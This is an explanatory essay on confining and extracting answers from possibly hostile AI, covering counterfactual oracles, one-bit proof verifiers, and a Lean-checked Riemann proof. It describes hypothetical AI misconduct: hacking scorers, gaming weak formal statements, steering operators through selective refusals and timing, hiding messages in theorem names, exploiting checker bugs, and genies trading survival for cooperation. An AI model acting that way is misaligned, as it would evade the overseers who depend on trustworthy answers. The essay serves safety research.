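Armstrong and O'Rourke describe both designs as safe up to potential superintelligence. That depends on several assumptions:

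- The box is secure, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.
- The oracle can't predict or influence the random draw, and nobody ever reads an erased answer.
- The oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring system or the source that supplies the true outcome.
- The oracle cares only about its reward for the current question.
- After an erasure, nobody puts the same question to another oracle.
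- A low-bandwidth oracle's list contains no dangerous answer, and the operators settle each reward before asking the next question.

The most important assumption is that the oracle can't manipulate the scoring system. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that the designers had only moved the difficulty, because they assumed a machine immune to manipulation and then concluded that there would be no manipulation. The operators can't watch for an attack, since they have promised not to look at erased answers.

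Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained why the assumption might be reasonable. The scorer can be extremely simple. It stores the oracle's answer, waits until someone has independently recorded the outcome, and measures the distance between the two. That gives the oracle far less to attack than a human reader or a language model judge would. The random draw also comes after the answer, so an oracle that can't predict the draw can't limit its good behavior to the episodes a machine scores.

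Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. He said that making the scorer very hard to hack runs into the same problems as boxing, because the operators are still running "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by many small corrections, wouldn't push an oracle toward hacking its scorer. He thought the real question was what goals the oracle would end up with.

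Wei Dai then found the problem harder than it had first seemed. An oracle's goal might be to give answers close to the truth, or it might be to make the scorer record a high score. Oracles with either goal behave identically until hacking becomes possible, so the operators can't tell from the scores which goal an oracle has. Even an oracle with the first goal might break out of its box and change the outcome to match its answer. The operators need an oracle that acts as though it has no influence on the outcome even when it does, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

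A scorer that only subtracts looks fairly safe when the answer is a single number, but text is harder to score safely. One entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested having a counterfactual oracle predict the best future posts on a forum for AI safety research, with a machine-learning model scoring how similar the predicted posts were to the real ones. The entrant acknowledged that the oracle might produce text that attacks the scoring model.

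Predicted text can also be dangerous when the oracle is honest and the scorer works perfectly. Another entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful message its operators would write, a week later, to their past selves, and then noticed a flaw. If the oracle's silence leads to a hostile AI taking over during that week, the hostile AI writes the message, and the oracle accurately predicts it and shows it to people who could still prevent the takeover. Wei Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to give up something in its own world to gain power in one that, from its point of view, never happened. That makes the attack less likely, but it depends on how the hostile AI reasons, which the operators don't control.

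### Other questions and other oracles

An oracle that cares about future questions has a reason to escape even when the current question offers no reward. Ofer, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, argued that training could produce such an oracle by accident. Suppose the training program randomly changes the oracle's settings whenever the oracle fails and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. After enough training, the oracle will probably be one that keeps succeeding, and one way to do that is to influence which questions come next. Ofer later withdrew the argument as it applied to gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary methods, which keep the most successful systems and discard the rest.

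Learning from rare erasures is also slow. At an erasure rate of 1%, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers must answer about 100,000 questions, and people read 99,000 of the replies. Critics worried that a half-trained oracle might produce an escape message by chance. Others thought this extremely unlikely because nothing in the training favors such messages, and said that operators could do most of the training before anyone reads an answer.

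An ordinary failure seems more likely. When an answer is erased, people will still want it, and Rubi and Johannes expect them to ask the question again in different words. If they do, the oracle learns from a world in which people have read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators from asking a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, for much the same reason.

That rule can't bind a competitor. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will see it but people will see the other's. Suppose two such oracles forecast the profit of the company with a baseline of 6, and investors react to whichever forecast they see. Each oracle answers 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, so the only consistent result is that both forecast 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling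 answer that each was designed to avoid.

In Holtman's version, the oracle plans its answers using a model of the world in which its screen always stays blank, while its real users read every answer. No answers are lost to erasure, but the oracle has to predict how its users would behave in front of a blank screen, which they never see. Holtman suggests it could learn from occasions when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question. A second oracle is still a problem, because the people in the model may consult it when the first one shows them nothing.

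### Training an oracle without a stake

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, criticize earlier oracle research for trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They propose training the AI inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Their predictor learns to explain a fixed collection of data, and its training never uses what happens after people read its answers. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the same predictor to estimate the risk that the release would cause certain kinds of harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high.

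The predictor therefore acts as its own verifier. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is less circular than it sounds, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if coordinated errors are rare to begin with and nothing in the training favors them. The proof doesn't cover ordinary prediction errors or people who misuse an honest predictor.

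Rubi and Johannes give a reason to doubt that fixed data is enough. A historical record contains no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome. An oracle that exploits its influence can therefore fit the record as well as one that ignores it, and the difference appears only once people read the answers.

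## A proof checker that releases only one bit

Pure mathematics has no self-fulfilling answers, because believing a false statement cannot make it provable. A forecast that a bank will fail, by contrast, can cause the failure if people believe it. Asking a confined AI only for proofs, and letting nothing out of the box except a proof checker's verdict, is about the strictest arrangement anyone has proposed. The standard complaint is that such a box would be safe but useless.

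### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky presented the idea as a dialogue in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and she proposes sealing it in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link to Earth. Bob replies that it could still manipulate whoever reads the answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that the AI could name the policy that helps a future hostile AI.

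Alice's last version works like this:

1. People write down a theorem in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics.
2. The AI tries to prove the theorem and passes its attempt to a verifier.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.
4. Thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, destroys the verifier and the proof with it.

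The policy question and the theorem each produce a single bit, like a low-bandwidth oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no". The AI could name either policy, but it can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can always get a 0 by submitting nonsense. A 1 therefore means that the theorem is provable, while a 0 means only that this AI didn't submit a valid proof.

All this assumes a verifier without bugs. In the discussion under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, one participant estimated that very good software has about one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. A proof checker can be shorter than 10,000 lines, but even a small kernel accepted the false Collatz disproof. Besides causing a wrong verdict, a bug could in the worst case let the file the verifier reads, which a hostile AI wrote, take over the machine.

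### Safe but useless

Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the box could advance mathematics beyond what people would achieve in two hundred years. Bob replies, from experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI safety organization where Yudkowsky works, that its researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they want. He says that if they had owned the box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own only perhaps a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them.

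Bob is looking for what he calls a pivotal achievement, such as an AI that can protect people from other superintelligent AIs. Two centuries of mathematics doesn't qualify, but the box would still be extremely valuable by ordinary standards.

Even mathematicians would lose a lot, though, because the verifier discards the proof. A commenter on Christiano's post asked what a proof of a famous conjecture would add if people could assume it was true. Another pointed to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which also made great progress on the modularity conjecture, a deeper claim that mathematicians proved in full a few years later. They would not have gained that progress from a box that only reported "1" for Fermat's Last Theorem.

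Alice's obvious next step is to let the AI suggest which theorems to prove. For example, it could outline a design for an AI that builds successors with the same goals, and prove that the design works. Bob is now "very worried". The proof may be valid, but the AI has written the definitions, and researchers will build whatever the definitions describe. He fears the design could hide "some deadly trick of decision theory" that lets the AI take over.

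Even without such tricks, an AI that can suggest any one of a million provable theorems can convey about 20 bits through its choice alone. If five researchers then spend two years developing the suggestion, the AI has chosen what they work on. The original box didn't allow this because people wrote every theorem themselves.

### Other problems with checkable answers

Many practical problems resemble proofs in that a good answer is easy to check and hard to find. A comment on the Arbital page recommends describing the box as a solver for one of them, known as satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes a whole formula true. Take

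(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Setting A and C to true and B to false works, and we can confirm this by checking each bracket. With 300 variables there are 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but checking any one setting is still quick.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. For "Does this theorem have a proof of under a million characters?", the certificate is the proof. For "Can a chip with at most 10,000 components do this job?", it could be the chip's design together with a proof that the design meets the specification. A verifier can check either certificate inside the box and output a single bit.

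In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed confining an AI with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its data stay encrypted. The operators encrypt the AI before running it, so nothing it does has a readable effect on the outside world. The verifier runs under the same encryption. The operators decrypt its one-bit verdict, and if the AI's answer has passed, they can choose to decrypt the answer too.

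*FHE can't save us* puts the extra computation for fully homomorphic encryption at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times the normal amount. A job that normally takes a day would therefore take between three and 2,700 years on the same hardware. The one-bit scheme doesn't depend on encryption, however, so operators could try it with an ordinary secure computer.

Christiano originally wanted to ask the boxed AI for a second AI that an automatic test could certify as friendly. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to certify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they learned to build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano expected certification to be easier but conceded that it was probably incredibly difficult. This difficulty is a version of Bob's complaint, because the verifier can check only what people know how to specify.

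### Extracting a design one bit at a time

Engineers who receive only a "yes" learn that a design exists but not what it is. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano proposes asking a series of yes-or-no questions whose answers spell out the design.

Suppose engineers can write every possible controller for a pump as a string of four bits, though a real one might take millions. Three strings meet their specification: 0110, 1001 and 1011. Only the AI knows them. If the engineers asked for a working design, the AI could choose which of the three to give them, a choice worth log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Instead, they settle the length first and then ask whether any working design starts with a given string.

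| Does a working design start with … | Verifier's output | What the engineers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0? | 1 | It starts with 0 |
| 00? | 0 | It starts with 01 |
| 010? | 0 | It starts with 011 |
| 0110? | 1 | It is 0110 |

For each 1, the AI has to give the verifier a complete working design that starts with the right string, which the verifier checks and then discards. Since the engineers always try 0 before 1, they end up with the first working design in alphabetical order. An AI that answers whenever it can has no control over which design that is, so its remaining choice falls from 1.6 bits to zero.

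Christiano allows two questions per bit for this method, so a design a million bits long would take about two million. He also describes a much faster method, which adds random conditions that each rule out about half of all possible answers. One condition might require an even number of 1s in a certain set of positions. If 1,024 answers work, ten such conditions leave about one. The operators use a few dozen questions to find how many conditions leave exactly one answer, then release that whole answer. Christiano estimates that 80 questions would be enough to extract a proof a trillion bits long.

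Both methods have the same weakness. The AI has to supply a design to produce a 1, but a 0 doesn't prove that no such design exists. Suppose the AI wants the engineers to build 1011. When they ask for a design that starts with 0, it submits nothing, and they wrongly conclude that every working design starts with 1. They ask for one that starts with 10 and get a 1. They ask for one that starts with 100, and again the AI submits nothing. The engineers arrive at 1011, although every 1 they received was true. By submitting nothing twice, the AI has regained its full choice among the three designs.

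### Proving that no answer exists

The engineers would be safer if the AI also had to prove each "no". That is harder, because one example proves that a design exists, but proving that none exists seems to require going through every possibility. Interactive proofs offer a way around this by letting a powerful but untrusted prover convince a much weaker checker by answering questions that the checker picks at random.

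Suppose you are color-blind and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you are different colors. You hold them behind your back, secretly toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, and bring them out. Your friend then says whether you swapped them. If the balls are the same color, your friend can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. So if your friend gets 20 in a row right, you have very good evidence that the colors differ, even though you still can't see them.

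In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that this approach works for any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. "Is there no working design that starts with 00?" is one such question.

The proof treats the question as a counting problem in which the AI claims that the number of working designs starting with 00 is zero. The checker can't count them itself, but it can write the count as a sum of values of a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 1. In each round, the AI states a simpler polynomial that it says results from adding up most of the terms. The checker tests whether this agrees with the previous claim and then replaces one variable with a random number. Two different polynomials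 of low degree have the same value at only a few points, so a false claim almost always leads to another false claim in the next round. By the last round, only one value is left, which the checker can calculate to detect the false claim.

With this extra step, the verifier can require either a design or a proof that none exists. The AI that was trying to send 1011 can't prove that no working design starts with 0, so at the first question it must either supply such a design or admit that it has no answer. The engineers could also ask for the first working design in alphabetical order. Only one string could pass, so they could safely release the whole string.

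The procedure may be too much work for the AI, which might have to add up 2³⁰⁰ terms for a 300-bit design unless it finds a shortcut. An AI that can find a good design in an hour might never prove that no earlier one exists. Christiano wanted a scheme for a genie that was smart but not omniscient, and doubted that such a genie could show it had found the shortest proof of a hard theorem. Without a proof that no earlier design exists, the engineers get whichever design the AI was willing to find and have to trust that it tried to find the first one.

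### Refusal and timing

Even the best verifier can't force an AI to answer. Suppose operators ask 20 questions and the AI could prove a correct answer to each. It can choose to answer or withhold each one, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. The AI therefore has 20 bits of choice even if every answer it gives is true.

People can base a decision on such a pattern without noticing. A laboratory might have 20 plans for a safer AI, all of which have some desirable mathematical property. It asks the box to prove the property for each plan, and the box returns a proof for only the seventh. The laboratory naturally builds the seventh, or spends the next year asking more detailed questions about it. If the AI knew that this plan had a flaw the property doesn't rule out, it has steered the laboratory toward a flawed plan by giving one true answer and refusing to give the other 19.

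Operators can reduce this influence by choosing all their questions in advance, so that a refusal can't change what they ask next. They would also have to decide in advance what to do with each possible set of answers, and few research projects could work that way. Another precaution is to give the same questions to several different AIs and to mix in problems that the AI should be able to solve. A refusal on one of these easy problems would look suspicious, but nobody could tell a refusal from an honest failure on the hard problems that people would build the box to solve.

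The AI has even more choice if the verdict comes out as soon as the verifier finishes, because it can then control when the verdict appears by choosing when to submit its proof. Suppose it has ten minutes and the operators can see the time to the nearest second. It can choose among 600 moments plus refusal, which gives it about 9.2 bits per question, or about 185 bits over 20 questions instead of 20. Christiano suggested a simple remedy in which the filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports its verdict at exactly the ten-minute mark, no matter when the proof arrived.

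He tried to use incentives to stop the AI from refusing to give a proof. In his story, the AI is a genie that hates humanity but cares even more about its own survival. The operators ask each genie one question, then free it into another world if the verifier outputs 1 and destroy it if the verifier outputs 0. Since a genie can't fake a proof, it can save itself only by finding one. The real-world counterpart would be an AI that cares only about whether people press a reward button before a punishment button.

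Commenters objected that the genies might cooperate without communicating. If one wanted paperclips, another staples and a third buckets, each could work out that the others were in the same position, and all could refuse every proof except one that contained a message to humanity. If the message led people to release an AI that served all of them a little, each might gain more than it risked. Christiano replied that the objection fails if each genie cares most about its own reward, since nothing the others do later could make up for losing it. But he couldn't prove that a rational AI would behave this way. It might, for instance, refuse to press its own reward button because it suspected that it was in a simulation. He eventually gave up on the scheme.

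An AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble even when it reveals only whether a theorem is true, as noted in the comment on the Arbital page. A one-bit verifier therefore works well for an AI that is cooperative or indifferent to what people do next, but less well for the hostile AI it was meant to contain.

### A test from cryptography

Part of Bob's complaint, that people don't know what to ask, doesn't apply to cryptography, because public standards specify every algorithm and key length. Operators could ask the AI for a program that computes private keys from public ones within a day. After the AI submits one, the verifier creates a thousand new key pairs, runs the program on the public keys, and outputs 1 if the program recovers the private keys. The verifier has to create the keys after it receives the program, because otherwise the program could contain the private keys.

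Some real attacks are about that easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a version of its language model Claude. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours that it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A Lean proof could help confirm it, but human experts would often still have to check that the theorem matches the claimed result.

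A few months later, a much more important discovery showed how people react when they learn little more than that a weakness exists. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

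On December 3 the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld their methods and said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They brought forward their own move to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

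The public had learned little more than one bit, that some widely used cryptography has a mathematical weakness. Yet governments issued urgent advice and large companies changed their plans. They could act on so little information because the replacement standards already existed and they needed only a reason to hurry. Calling one checked bit "useless" therefore seems too strong, because it can be very useful when people already know what they would do with a "yes".

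But these findings did not come from a one-bit system. Researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both companies are keeping details secret. The companies also worked closely with the US government, which told Britain about the discovery through classified channels. The officials who issued the warning had much more than one bit of information, and most other people acted because they trusted those officials. The episode doesn't meet Bob's standard either, since replacing weak ciphers makes the internet safer but wouldn't stop a hostile superintelligence.

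Christiano's guarantee for a box built out of encryption holds only if the AI inside can't break the encryption, and AI is now helping people find weaknesses in cryptography they have relied on for years. Homomorphic encryption and the new post-quantum standards both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is reassuring that the December findings don't affect those standards, but a box for a superintelligence would have to withstand a much stronger attacker.

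Saying so little also caused problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, described people piecing together clues from social media posts and the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. One prominent executive advised assuming that both main types of encryption on today's web were affected. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade, which could take important systems offline. A one-bit oracle would often leave people in this position, with a true answer and very little other information. An AI that wanted the world to replace its security software in a hurry could start the rush by proving one cipher weak, and it could choose which cipher by refusing to answer questions about the others.

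## The Riemann hypothesis proof released only as computer code

The Riemann hypothesis was Alice's example of a question for her one-bit box. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no explanatory paper. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it through.

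Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer at a predictable average rate, and it limits how far they can stray from that average. Riemann worked with the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

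### The release

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The argument is based on Stepanov's method, which proves a counterpart of the hypothesis for certain curves by using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it, a chain of constructions known as theta lifts. He admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

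Reports disagree about how long a written version would be. In the note, Alpöge said a prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long and called it "obviously inappropriate" to post such "slop". Three days later he admitted on X that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the draft at 60,000 pages, which is the better figure because Alpöge withdrew the larger one.

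Even 60,000 pages is a poor guide to how long the argument needs to be. Alpöge wrote that he had gone for length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. On November 25 his colleague Luke Sernau released a version of about 76,000 lines, which he had cut down with other Anthropic staff and Claude. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, estimated that this would make less than 1,300 pages of prose, but that estimate is scaled down from the joke figure. The same calculation starting from 60,000 pages gives about 310.

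### Four questions for AI-written Lean code

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to what people can conclude when they hear that a proof passed Lean. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he set out four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement match the one people have in mind?
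2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the checker?

The certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities, went through the same four points one by one and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

### Reading the statement

Buzzard's example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He offers this formal statement:

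`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, since a file may state something false, but it won't accept a proof of it.

That mistake would do little harm, since people would notice it when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to exclude zero but writes that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for *some* n of at least 3, instead of for every such n. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ < c(a³ + b³) = c⁴, and n = 4 works. This is a complete proof, and Lean would accept it. An AI rewarded for getting proofs past the checker would have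 an incentive to prove this version instead of the real theorem.

A Lean expert would probably spot either mistake quickly, but some statements are far longer. When Buzzard wrote, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was Axiom's proof of it, presumably because a wrong list of groups would usually make the theorem false. This is good evidence against honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a generator that writes both the definitions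 and the proof, because the generator could adjust the definitions until the proof worked.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year before the proof. The statement is that if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

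The third assumption addresses a problem much like Buzzard's zero. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version left out the assumption, until Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. Without the assumption, the formal hypothesis would have been false if the arbitrary value had been 0, because 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part. The value isn't 0, so the assumption makes no difference.

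Anyone who wants to trust the whole release has to read about twenty lines, plus any parts of Mathlib they don't already trust. Most of those lines concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge called this part the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though mathematicians often use that name for a much wider family of functions. The L-function statements came with the release, so experts had spent less time on them than on Mathlib's. The communities' certificate mentions only the original hypothesis.

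### Compiling 17 million lines

Buzzard knew from experience that the second question can take a lot of work to answer. In August 2026, Claude had turned a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for decades, and Anthropic presented the checking, not the mathematics, as new. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude took about eleven days and produced 13 million lines.

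Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete all his files. When he tried to compile it, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. This was a real check, but he ran it on hardware lent by the company whose work he was checking.

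Outsiders could check the Riemann proof themselves. Jay reports that the original code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server. Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all obtained the same export, a file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every definition and step in a plain form. Sernau's shorter version takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof was far quicker than finding it, but for the first few days only people with access to large computers could check it from scratch.

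### Matching the proof to the statement

Code can compile and still prove something other than what its title suggests. An AI could reuse the name of a standard definition for something simpler, or add the hypothesis itself as an axiom. It could also leave a gap in the proof, which Lean allows if the gap is marked with `sorry`.

Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches that statement. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs the results of these and other checks at MIT. He found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the underlying Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

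That last check matters because a statement can change meaning when the library's definitions change. The statements in Sernau's version have the same text as the originals, but it uses a different release of Mathlib, in which some lower-level definitions differ. Sutherland pointed out that nobody had formally checked whether the two versions are equivalent. They very probably are, but the missing check shows why someone has to keep track of which Mathlib release a proof was built on.

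### Bugs in the checker

The fourth question would have seemed paranoid a year earlier. In August 2026 Leo de Moura published the postmortem on the kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It was a soundness bug, which means that the kernel accepted a step that doesn't follow from the rules. One such step is enough to let a file prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and from a contradiction it can prove any statement, including both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

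A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a generator that deliberately searches for one is more likely to. It could also hide the bad step in many places among the 17 million lines.

The main defense is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Suppose a bad step has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past any one checker. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that it gets past five of them is one in ten billion. That calculation is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker can target the checkers' flaws deliberately, and the Collatz disproof got past two checkers. Extra checkers still make an attack harder, since the attacker needs a flaw in each one, and they help most when the generator has never seen their code.

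The Riemann proof passed Lean's own kernel and other independent checkers, including nanoda, which is written in Rust, one in C#, and one in Java. It also passed con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, both of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. All of these programs read the exported file, which can't run code, so malicious instructions in the original source could not have interfered with them.

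Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证。* (2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If these had been the only checks, a hostile Claude could have written a false proof, a checker that accepts it and a misleading log. But the certificate also relied on Lean's own kernel and third-party checkers, and Sutherland posted the files and commands so that anyone could repeat the tests without Claude.

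The results also needed some interpretation. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its time limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. In principle, a generator can exploit inconclusive results like these, because people get used to explaining away anything short of a clear "yes". Here the explanations were easy to test, and no checker rejected the proof.

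Accounts also differ on when Lean's own kernel finished checking the export. The communities listed it among the finished programs on November 21, while Maier said the check was still running the next morning. The discrepancy matters very little, because the kernel had already accepted all 175,187 compiled files one by one on the first day.

### The people who were still involved

Claude was not confined while it worked on the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. Alpöge's own note gives a shorter timeline, from October 6 to November 16, though it may leave out earlier work. He says that he pointed out the direction, that Claude found the key chain of theta lifts, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

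Claude could have used its weeks of conversation with Alpöge to steer him toward one problem or method over another, and no proof checker would have detected it. But convincing him that a bad proof was correct would not have led other mathematicians to accept it, because the verdict didn't depend on his opinion.

The announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock market debut, and some people suspected a commercial motive, which Alpöge denied. Outsiders could run the code to check whether the company had exaggerated, which would have taken months with an ordinary proof of this size.

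The experts who certified the proof had to trust a short statement and a set of tools. They didn't have to follow an argument, so the quality of Claude's explanations made no difference to them. In a *Scientific American* interview that Maier cites, Sutherland put the chance of anything "fishy" at about zero, which he could do without understanding the proof.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, Vakil had to add a note that readers had found problems with the help of AI models. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed,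 and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Months of expert reading, the usual way to check a proof, had not settled whether Masullo's was correct, while checking Anthropic's much longer code took a day.

Claude had a great deal of freedom, however, when measured by the choices left to it. If it could have given each of the 819,000 theorems either of two names, the names alone would carry 819,000 bits, enough for about 100,000 characters of hidden text. Lean also accepts both the original proof and a rewrite less than a hundredth as long, which shows how little the kernel constrains a generator.

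Hardly anyone has looked at most of this code, so a message hidden there could directly persuade very few people. But volunteers have used other AI systems to map and explain the code. Such a message could in principle influence those systems, and through them the people who read their explanations.

### Why the theorem is true

Knowing that the hypothesis is true was very useful, even without knowing how the proof works. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. All of these now hold without the assumption. Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the sums of the divisors of whole numbers that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

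Mathematicians still wanted to understand the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard told *The Register*, as quoted by McBurnett. On December 1 hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theater in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the problem also requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

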